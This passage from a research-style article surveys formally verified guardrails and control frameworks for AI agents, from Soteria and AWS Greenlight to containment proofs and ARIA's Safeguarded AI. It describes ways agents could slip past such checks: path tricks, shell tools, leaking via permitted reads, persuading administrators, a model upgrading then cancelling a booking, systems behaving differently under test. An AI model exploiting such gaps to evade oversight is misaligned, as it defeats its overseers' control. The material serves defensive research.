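He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 longer tasks involving files, documents and other software. They compared Soteria with an agent that had no guardrail and with three existing systems. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, applies hand-written rules, each with a triggering action and conditions to test. Agent Behavioral Contracts checks conditions on the agent's actions and the state of its environment.

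*Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no formal rule. Soteria's conformance was 100% for every model and set of tasks, while that of the alternatives ranged from 41.9% to 93.0%. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, first for the best alternative and then for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Longer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
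| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0%; 60.0% | 20.2%; 35.1% | 2.3%; 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0%; 62.0% | 38.6%; 45.6% | 2.3%; 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0%; 70.0% | 31.6%; 56.1% | 4.7%; 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0%; 88.0% | 46.5%; 90.4% | 11.6%; 18.6% |

Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a completed task if the agent broke a rule along the way. When all completed tasks count, Opus finished 30.2% of the longer tasks without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. Haiku's rate fell from 16.3% to 9.3% with Soteria.

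On the retail tasks, however, Opus improved by either measure. Without a guardrail, it completed 53.5% of them, with or without violations. It often gathered all the necessary information and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange or refund. With Soteria, the plan specified which action to take.

On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent, because the model wrote a new plan at every turn of the conversation. With Opus, an airline task cost 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without it. The longer jobs needed only one plan each, and on those Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent for all four models.

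These comparisons come from single runs. He et al. repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing Soteria only three revisions of each plan. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria's conformance was 100% in all five runs, while AgentSpec's averaged 91.2%.

Another experiment added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives conformance, the number of violations, and the share of tasks completed without a violation.

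| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74%; 13; 44% | 54%; 27; 32% |
| With verification | 80%; 10; 46% | 56%; 24; 32% |
| With verification and sub-plans | 80%; 12; 50% | 58%; 22; 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 100%; 0; 60% | 100%; 0; 62% |

Verifying the plans removed only a few violations, and the monitor removed the rest. The experiment didn't include the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the plans added to the final success rates.

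### What 100% conformance leaves out

The conformance score uses the same formal rules that the monitor enforces. If the monitor blocks every call that would break a rule, the score for that rule has to be 100%. This result is good evidence that the software works, but it doesn't show whether any rules are missing or wrong.

A language model drafted the formulas, and He and colleagues checked them by hand, clause by clause, for every policy rule about changing data that can be expressed in terms of tool calls. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 98 formulas in total. While auditing the results, they corrected some formulas that misstated the policy and added others that were missing. Careful review by experts had therefore missed some errors, and more may remain.

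The published airline rules contain at least one apparent gap. In an example plan, an insured passenger may cancel only for health or weather reasons, but the corresponding formula accepts any insured reservation, regardless of the reason. An agent could therefore cancel because an insured passenger had changed their mind and still score 100% on conformance.

Another gap involves a workaround that GPT-5.4-mini used without a guardrail. The policy lets business-class passengers cancel, so the model upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave this full credit, but He and colleagues think the policy does not permit it. Their formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and ran the flown check would apparently satisfy both cancellation rules.

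### Translating a whole policy

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, and translating hundreds of rules into a formal language by hand is slow. *Autoformalization* uses a language model to do the translation. A checker can then enforce the translated rules exactly, including any mistakes in them.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to translate an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records into Cedar, a language for access policies that AWS developed. The policy came from earlier work by Hong and colleagues, who had hand-coded 23 of the rules (26%). Cedar's tools checked the translated rules for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never have any effect. A second language model judged whether the translated rules matched the original text.

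Mondl and colleagues report that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones, but they don't say how many of the 88 rules theirs cover or how many they translated correctly. Instead, they replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many the rules would have blocked. Of the 29 blocking rules that took effect in these tests, 15 came from the policy text. The other 14 were not in that text, so a language model had copied them from Hong's software.

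The block rate is a poor measure of translation quality, because a rule that banned all changes would score 100%. In ordinary tasks, where nobody tried to mislead the agent, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that blocked the most calls required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before each change. The recorded agents probably had nobody to ask. If so, these rules would block every change, including sensible ones. Mondl and colleagues did not test whether an agent could still do its job under the rules, and they warn that developers may switch off a policy that is too strict.

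Cedar is also *stateless*, meaning it judges each request using only the information supplied with that request. To enforce the airline's flown check, the surrounding software would have to remember past checks and include them in the request. The same is true of a limit on a customer's total refunds.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun had a language model write AgentSpec rules and measured the rules' errors. For agents that control household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were unsafe, but the rules caught only 71% of the unsafe actions, which is the more important figure for a hard constraint.

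VeriGuard, a system that Google researchers published in 2025, adds a proof to this process. A language model writes the program that will check the agent's actions, and a verifier proves that the program satisfies a formal statement of the safety requirement. The proof catches mistakes in the program, but it would not catch a mistake in translating the user's request into the formal statement.

He and colleagues suggest that a system from An, Bayless and others at Amazon could reduce the manual effort in Soteria. The system, described in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, first translates a policy into logic, with optional human help. It then translates a statement, such as a chatbot's answer to a customer, several times and uses a solver to check that the translations mean the same thing. The Amazon team reports soundness above 99%, which means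 the system very rarely approved a statement that did not follow from the policy. The figure is for statements rather than tool calls.

A solver can compare translations of a rule in the same way. Let $i$ mean that a passenger is insured, $h$ that the reason for cancelling is health and $w$ that it is weather. One translation of the insurance rule is $i$, and another is $i \land (h \lor w)$. A solver searching for a case where the two differ returns $i$ true and $h$ and $w$ false, which describes an insured passenger cancelling for some other reason. Someone who knows the policy can then decide which translation is right. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that both translations share.

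### Asking a solver what a policy allows

Rules that each look reasonable may together allow something nobody intended. A solver is most useful for finding such cases, because it can search all possible requests before the agent makes any.

NVIDIA applies this to OpenShell, its open-source software for running agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. A supervisor outside the agent's part of the sandbox checks each outgoing network request against a policy, and can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor also keeps the real passwords from the agent and inserts them only after a request passes the checks. A separate tool, the Policy Prover, verifies what a policy permits. According to its guide, *Policy Prover*, the tool translates the policy into constraints and uses Z3 to check whether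 any concrete values would satisfy a dangerous property.

A small example shows how such a query works. Suppose a policy has two rules. The agent may read from any server, and it may send any request to ports 8000 to 9000, which the company uses for its own test servers. The engineer wants to know whether the agent can write to a server outside the company. Let $w$ mean that the request is a write, $c$ that the server belongs to the company, and $p$ the port number. Z3 receives the formula

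$$\bigl(\lnot w \,\lor\, 8000 \le p \le 9000\bigr) \;\land\; w \;\land\; \lnot c.$$

The first bracket describes the requests that the policy allows, and the rest describes the danger. Z3 finds a solution, for instance a write to port 8000 on an outside server. The second rule was meant for the company's own servers but doesn't say so. The engineer adds that condition:

$$\bigl(\lnot w \,\lor\, (8000 \le p \le 9000 \land c)\bigr) \;\land\; w \;\land\; \lnot c.$$

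Z3 now reports that no solution exists. Since $w$ is true, the first bracket can be true only if $c$ is true, which contradicts $\lnot c$. This proves that the policy permits no writes to outside servers on any port, which no number of test requests could establish.

The proof covers only the property that the engineer chose to check. The agent is still allowed to read from any server, so it could leak a customer's details by requesting a web page whose address contains them. To rule this out, the engineer would have to anticipate the leak and check for it separately. The prover must also model every feature of the policy language that affects the result, or else report that it cannot decide.

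Checks of this kind become more important when language models write the policies. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent may write a policy that fits the existing tests but fails badly on other inputs. In August 2026, Google released a tool that uses Z3 to prove properties of rules written in its Common Expression Language.

### AWS Greenlight

In 2025, AWS introduced a policy feature that checks an agent's tool calls from outside the agent's code and blocks unauthorized actions, using rules that companies write in Cedar (*Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*, 2025). In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which also helps to write the rules and analyzes them before they take effect.

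*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a team sets rules for an agent. The agent cannot use any tool or reach any network destination unless the team allows it. A language model drafts rules from material that the team selects, such as written procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to find rules that conflict and ways for the agent to reach something it should not. The team can see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, which helps it find rules that are too strict. Once the team approves the rules, a gateway or a sandbox enforces them on each call.

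Greenlight also checks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action, as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. For example, reading customer records and emailing people outside the company may each be harmless, but an agent that does the first and then the second can leak the records. According to Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a solver checks all the orders in which the agent could call its tools, and rules can depend on what has already happened in the task; stateless rules alone cannot do this.

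Dickson praises AWS for documenting the limits of these proofs. The analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover the consequences. A rule covers only the spelling of a value it was written for, so a ban on payments to "Acme Ltd" would miss "ACME Limited". Some checks end without an answer. Dickson adds that mathematics can be used to show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that its rules are right.

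Some instructions may have no useful formal version. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, points out that a finance department can set a refund limit, but that an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it.

AWS has not published how often Greenlight's drafted rules are wrong or how many legitimate calls they block. Early customers include Delta Air Lines and LoanLogics, which wants to check its agents against thousands of mortgage policies. If these customers publish their results, they may provide better evidence than the small benchmarks. Customers will have to make sure their agents cannot reach the same tools another way, because Greenlight's permission check covers only the gateway that a team specifies.

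## Whether the approach reaches the constraints that matter for advanced AI

A payment gateway can enforce a refund limit, but the outcomes people fear most from advanced AI are much more serious. Agents might copy confidential data to outside servers, move large sums without permission, write software that attackers can break into, or deceive their human supervisors. A solver can guarantee that a system avoids such an outcome only under five conditions.

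1. Engineers can write the requirement as a formula over variables that the solver receives.
2. Those variables match the facts they stand for.
3. Every effect that could break the requirement passes through the check.
4. The solver answers in time, or the system can safely wait or refuse.
5. The actions that remain are enough to do the job.

A computer that is switched off satisfies almost any safety rule, so the last condition decides whether anyone will use the system.

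### Four requirements

| Condition | No unapproved network connection | A spending limit | No memory errors in generated code | No deception of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formula exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for substitutes |
| Variables match the facts | Yes | Yes, if the running total is right | Yes, if the processor model is right | No |
| Every effect passes the check | In a sandbox with one exit | Payments do; promises may not | If only checked programs can run | Yes, if every message does |
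| Answer in time | Yes | Yes | If each program comes with a proof | For substitutes |
| Useful actions remain | Usually | Usually | If models can write the proofs | Few under a strict rule |

Restricting an agent to approved servers is the easiest case. Each connection request contains the address that the operating system uses to make the connection. No neural network has to recognize anything, so the grounding errors in the driving examples cannot occur. Checking the address against a list takes almost no time.

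This requirement is narrower than it may seem. In the OpenShell example, an agent could leak a customer's details through connections that the policy permitted. A rule against leaks is harder to write, because checking whether a message depends on a secret requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. Wayne (2026) warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+, a popular specification language, cannot express some properties at all. Its formulas describe one sequence of states at a time, so comparing runs takes a workaround or another language. Proofs that a system prevents leaks do exist for small systems. The verification company Proofcraft (2026) has proved, under a list of assumptions, that the operating-system kernel seL4 prevents applications on 64-bit Arm processors from learning information without authorization.

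A checker can enforce a daily spending limit nearly as well as a list of servers. The amount is a number in each payment request, and the checker keeps a running total. If 100 remains and two agents each request 80 at the same moment, a checker that reads the balance twice before updating it will approve both. It must handle requests one at a time and deduct each amount on approval. Email is a larger problem, because an agent that can write to suppliers can accept an offer for 5,000, and the company may then owe the money although no payment request has reached the checker. To prevent this, the checker would have to recognize promises in ordinary language, which raises the grounding problem again.

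A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it should not, and attackers can often use such errors to take over a computer. Ruling out memory errors suits formal methods, because compiled code has an exact meaning and engineers designed the processor to follow written rules. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it contains a memory error, but a system can reject any program that comes without a proof that it has none. Checking a finished proof also avoids most of the timeouts that AGDecode had.

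Nobody has a satisfactory formula for deception, which roughly means giving someone a false belief on purpose. A formula would need variables for what the user believes and what the model intends, but the solver receives only text. An engineer can enforce a substitute, such as a rule that every figure in a financial reply must match the company's records, and this blocks some lies. But an agent could still truthfully report that a fund gained 12% last year and leave out that it lost 40% the year before. Restricting the agent to replies that people have approved in advance would be safer, but there would then be little reason to use a language model.

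### Containment verification

For rules about actions, a proof can leave out the language model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the framework, the ordinary program that receives the model's output and carries out the actions. It uses Dafny, the same verifier that Soteria applies to an agent's plans.

In the Dafny code, the model is a function without a body. The code specifies the type of value the function returns but not how the model chooses it, so the proof has to hold for every value of that type. The guarantee for solver layers likewise covers every raw output.

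The model returns an *action*, such as "read this file", with its arguments. The framework responds with a *boundary event*. This is an effect on the outside world or, if the framework rejects the action, an event with no effect. The safety policy is a formula

$$\Pi(s, a, e, s'),$$

where $s$ is the state before the step, $a$ is the action, $e$ is the event and $s'$ is the state afterwards. For example, a policy could permit a payment event only if the total recorded in $s'$ is at most 1,000.

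The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The first is a simplified state machine that contains only what matters for the policy, and Dafny proves by induction that it never emits a forbidden event, whatever actions arrive. The second is a detailed model of how the framework operates. Dafny proves that each step of the detailed model matches a step of the simplified machine with the same action and a corresponding event, and that if the simplified step satisfies the policy, so does the detailed one. This relation is called *refinement*.

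The theorem's proof takes any run of the detailed model and builds the matching run of the simplified machine one step at a time. The simplified run satisfies the policy, so the detailed run does too. The language model may therefore request any action of the declared type, in any order, and the framework will still emit only permitted events.

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to a version of PocketFlow, a minimal framework that represents an agent as a graph of steps, in which the agent has four kinds of action. The policy restricts file reads to a chosen folder, restricts tool calls to an approved list and limits the number of steps. Suppose the folder is `/work`, the only approved tool is a search engine and the limit is 20 steps. The model can ask to read `/home/passwords`, delete a database or take a 21st step, but these requests will have no effect.

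Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. When Moon and Varshney ran it on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

A more capable model gains no advantage inside this interface, because the proof covers every action it could choose. Tests of the model's behaviour give less assurance, since they may miss a rare failure or one that appears only outside the test. But PocketFlow is small. A programmer could write its three checks in a few lines, and the proof adds assurance that the surrounding code provides no way to bypass them. This assurance would be worth more for a framework with dozens of kinds of action, a case Moon and Varshney leave to future work.

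### Effects that bypass the proof

The guarantee for a running system assumes *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent goes through the verified interface. A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands technically satisfies this assumption, but all its effects pass through a single action, "run this command", so a rule about reading files gives no protection if a command can read any file. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that such a tool removes most of the guarantee. This is a serious limitation for programming agents, which do much of their work through a shell.

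Even a file path may not show where the file is. In many operating systems, two dots mean "the folder above", so `/work/../home/passwords` begins with `/work` but refers to a file outside it. A policy that checked only the beginning of the path would permit the read, and the proof would still be valid. The framework has to work out which file the path refers to before it applies the rule.

The proof also doesn't cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware, which are common enough to matter. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite parts of the standard Python interpreter in the proof language Lean, which led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of them describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, but most sandboxes depend on an unverified operating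 system. Their paper cites a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. A verified kernel such as seL4 could provide a stronger base.

The specification can also be empty, because a model that sees the program may merely restate what the program does. Moon and Varshney used Claude models to write the specifications and proofs for two agents. To avoid such restatements, the step that writes the safety property has no access to the program in the main version of the method. Automatic tests then check that the proof fails when its main content is deleted or a plausible mistake is introduced. All four runs passed these tests, and Dafny verified each path through the agents in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

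One result, however, was worthless. The second agent searched documents, but the template for the safety property had no field for searches. In the comparison run, the model could see the program but left the nearest field unused. The record was therefore always empty, which made a rule of the form "every recorded item is permitted" true by default, and the proof passed every test without constraining anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to at least one event that can occur.

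The method deliberately excludes truthfulness and manipulation because they depend on what a message means. If the policy permits the agent to send replies, the proof holds for every possible reply, including lies. This gap can also weaken the other constraints. For example, an agent could persuade an administrator to add a server to the approved list, then send data there without breaking the policy.

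### Guaranteed safe AI

A policy on boundary events does not cover their consequences. An approved email may cause a panic, and an approved instruction to a laboratory may produce something toxic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending guarantees to such consequences.

Their proposal, like a shield, relies on a world model and a safety specification, but at a much larger scale. A *verifier* produces evidence that the AI system satisfies the specification in that model. The evidence can be a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that becomes exact as the verifier uses more computation.

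Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which means having no model, to level 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 requires no model because the specification holds in every possible world. A rule about which connections an agent may open comes close to level 5, since it doesn't depend on how the outside world behaves.

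Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. A level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. Level 3 covers handwritten rules for limited properties, such as the rules in most shields. At level 4, a logical formula can contain neural networks that recognize concepts such as "injured person". This lets the formula express more, but makes the guarantee depend on whether those networks recognize the concepts correctly.

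The case for all this work starts with the weakness of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A more advanced system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI today with early civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

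Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, also among the 17, had made a stronger claim in 2023, arguing that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes one way to apply this to neural networks. A network learns from examples to add numbers, and a program analyzes the network and writes Python code that does the same task. Dafny then proves that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Users can run the code and discard the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example and says his group is extending it to other algorithms. The method needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for addition but not for reading a customer's letter.

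Tegmark would also ban building artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as governments ban selling drugs without them.

### Can anyone model the relevant part of the world?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal errors but had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

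Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In Dickson's view, proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and Google researchers' map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

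A reader replied to Dickson that he attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one its advocates made. The reader argues that a DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it will not produce certain known pathogens, without having to predict the effects of every sequence. This correction is fair. Software can compare orders with a list, and this check satisfies the five conditions if every order goes through it. But it provides no assurance about pathogens that are not on the list.

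Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a 99% chance of safety over 10,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about one in a million. Establishing that bound with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about three million steps without an error, and the result would not cover conditions unlike those observed.

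They also argue that an accurate model of the world must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out dangerous plans reliably. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't provide the model that a verifier needs. An AI system only has to predict the consequences of its own plan, while a safety proof has to cover every way any permitted action could cause harm. People might also be unable to inspect the system's model.

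For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible reactions instead of predicting one. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for each reaction. This works for a car that drives slowly enough to stop whenever a pedestrian steps out, but less well for a chatbot. If the range includes everything a person might do after reading a message, almost any message could lead to harm, so the verifier will permit almost nothing. A narrower range permits more useful messages but requires a defensible theory of how people respond to them.

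Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to build such models, even where they cannot support a strong guarantee. Dickson accepts using models for estimates but objects to calling the result a guarantee. He points out that engineers who model bridges and drones claim only estimates.

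Dickson raises a further problem that better models would not solve. Even if a DNA synthesizer comes with a valid proof, the buyer still has to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no defective parts or hidden changes. A person using a chatbot over the internet can inspect even less. Such guarantees would therefore require continuing inspections of hardware and software, which AI companies may resist.

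*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, agrees that the necessary biology is far beyond current science. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves. Developers who built only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would also struggle to compete.

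### How ARIA changed its programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded research on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind *gatekeepers*, systems that verify the AI's outputs before they take effect.

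In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency would no longer fund a specialist team to develop AI for this purpose. Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

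Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

The transfer of money is a sign of progress, since ARIA expects other developers to supply the AI at no cost to the programme. But lower expectations of an agreement set back the original safety case, because a gatekeeper constrains only the developers who use it, and they have a reason to avoid it if their competitors' systems can act more freely.

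The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall suits formal proof because it receives exact data and can inspect every packet on the connection. It would help protect the public from attackers who use AI, including AI that has no gatekeeper. This purpose differs from the original one because the proof constrains what can reach the power grid, not the attacker's AI. ARIA expects to finish the programme at the end of 2027.

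### Cheaper proofs

Formal proof used to take too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models have changed this, and their tendency to make things up matters less here than elsewhere. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model can try again.

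Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Developers had already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, which means running a test program on huge numbers of varied inputs to look for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. Each one will finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could never try all of these inputs, because there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ of them.

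The proofs are long, but they take little human effort because nobody has to write or read them. According to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), Claude wrote a billion lines for the project in the proof language Rocq. That is an average of about four million lines per test program, or 20 times the length of the seL4 proof.

These guarantees assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design that is relatively easy to model. Most servers and desktop computers use the more complicated x86 design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the complete behaviour of one x86 program running on Linux. The proof applies to the compiled program, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it. If this method extends to larger programs, requiring AI-written code to come with a proof of memory safety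 could become practical for ordinary computers.

A proof still covers only what its model includes. *Who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, whose correctness the proof relied on. Symbolic Software (2026) criticizes the developers of a verified cryptographic library that produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal component. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, advises developers to state exactly what they have verified and what they assume. This advice also applies to a framework that limits an AI agent, because an agent that is good at finding bugs can look for them in whatever the proof leaves out.

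### The specification still needs people

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work goes into deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report this shift from their work at a verification company. In their view, a language model that translates a program into formal logic can be very good at finding bugs but does not yet establish that the program is correct. Ammann similarly argues in a plan for ARIA that people end up trusting the specifications and assumptions, so these need the most careful review.

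The review is easier when a written specification already exists. Cryptography has published standards that define the correct output for every input. In Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, AI agents write the proofs, and people mostly review the formal version of each standard and the main properties.

The review takes time even when the source is precise. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company verified the mathematics in a paper. Most of the human work went into definitions and statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a complete cryptographic protocol, a reviewer can have to read about a thousand lines of Lean. Reviewing the definitions and statements was still much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

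Network rules and spending limits are usually short enough for such a review, and one definition of memory safety can apply to many programs. Harm and deception have no agreed standard to translate, and people disagree about particular cases. ARIA's programme includes research on how the people affected by an AI system could deliberate over acceptable risks and combine their preferences into a specification. Such deliberation might set a numerical limit on a power grid's risk, which a solver can use. A rule against deception would also need a reliable way to find out what a model believes, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for systems whose internal workings nobody can read.
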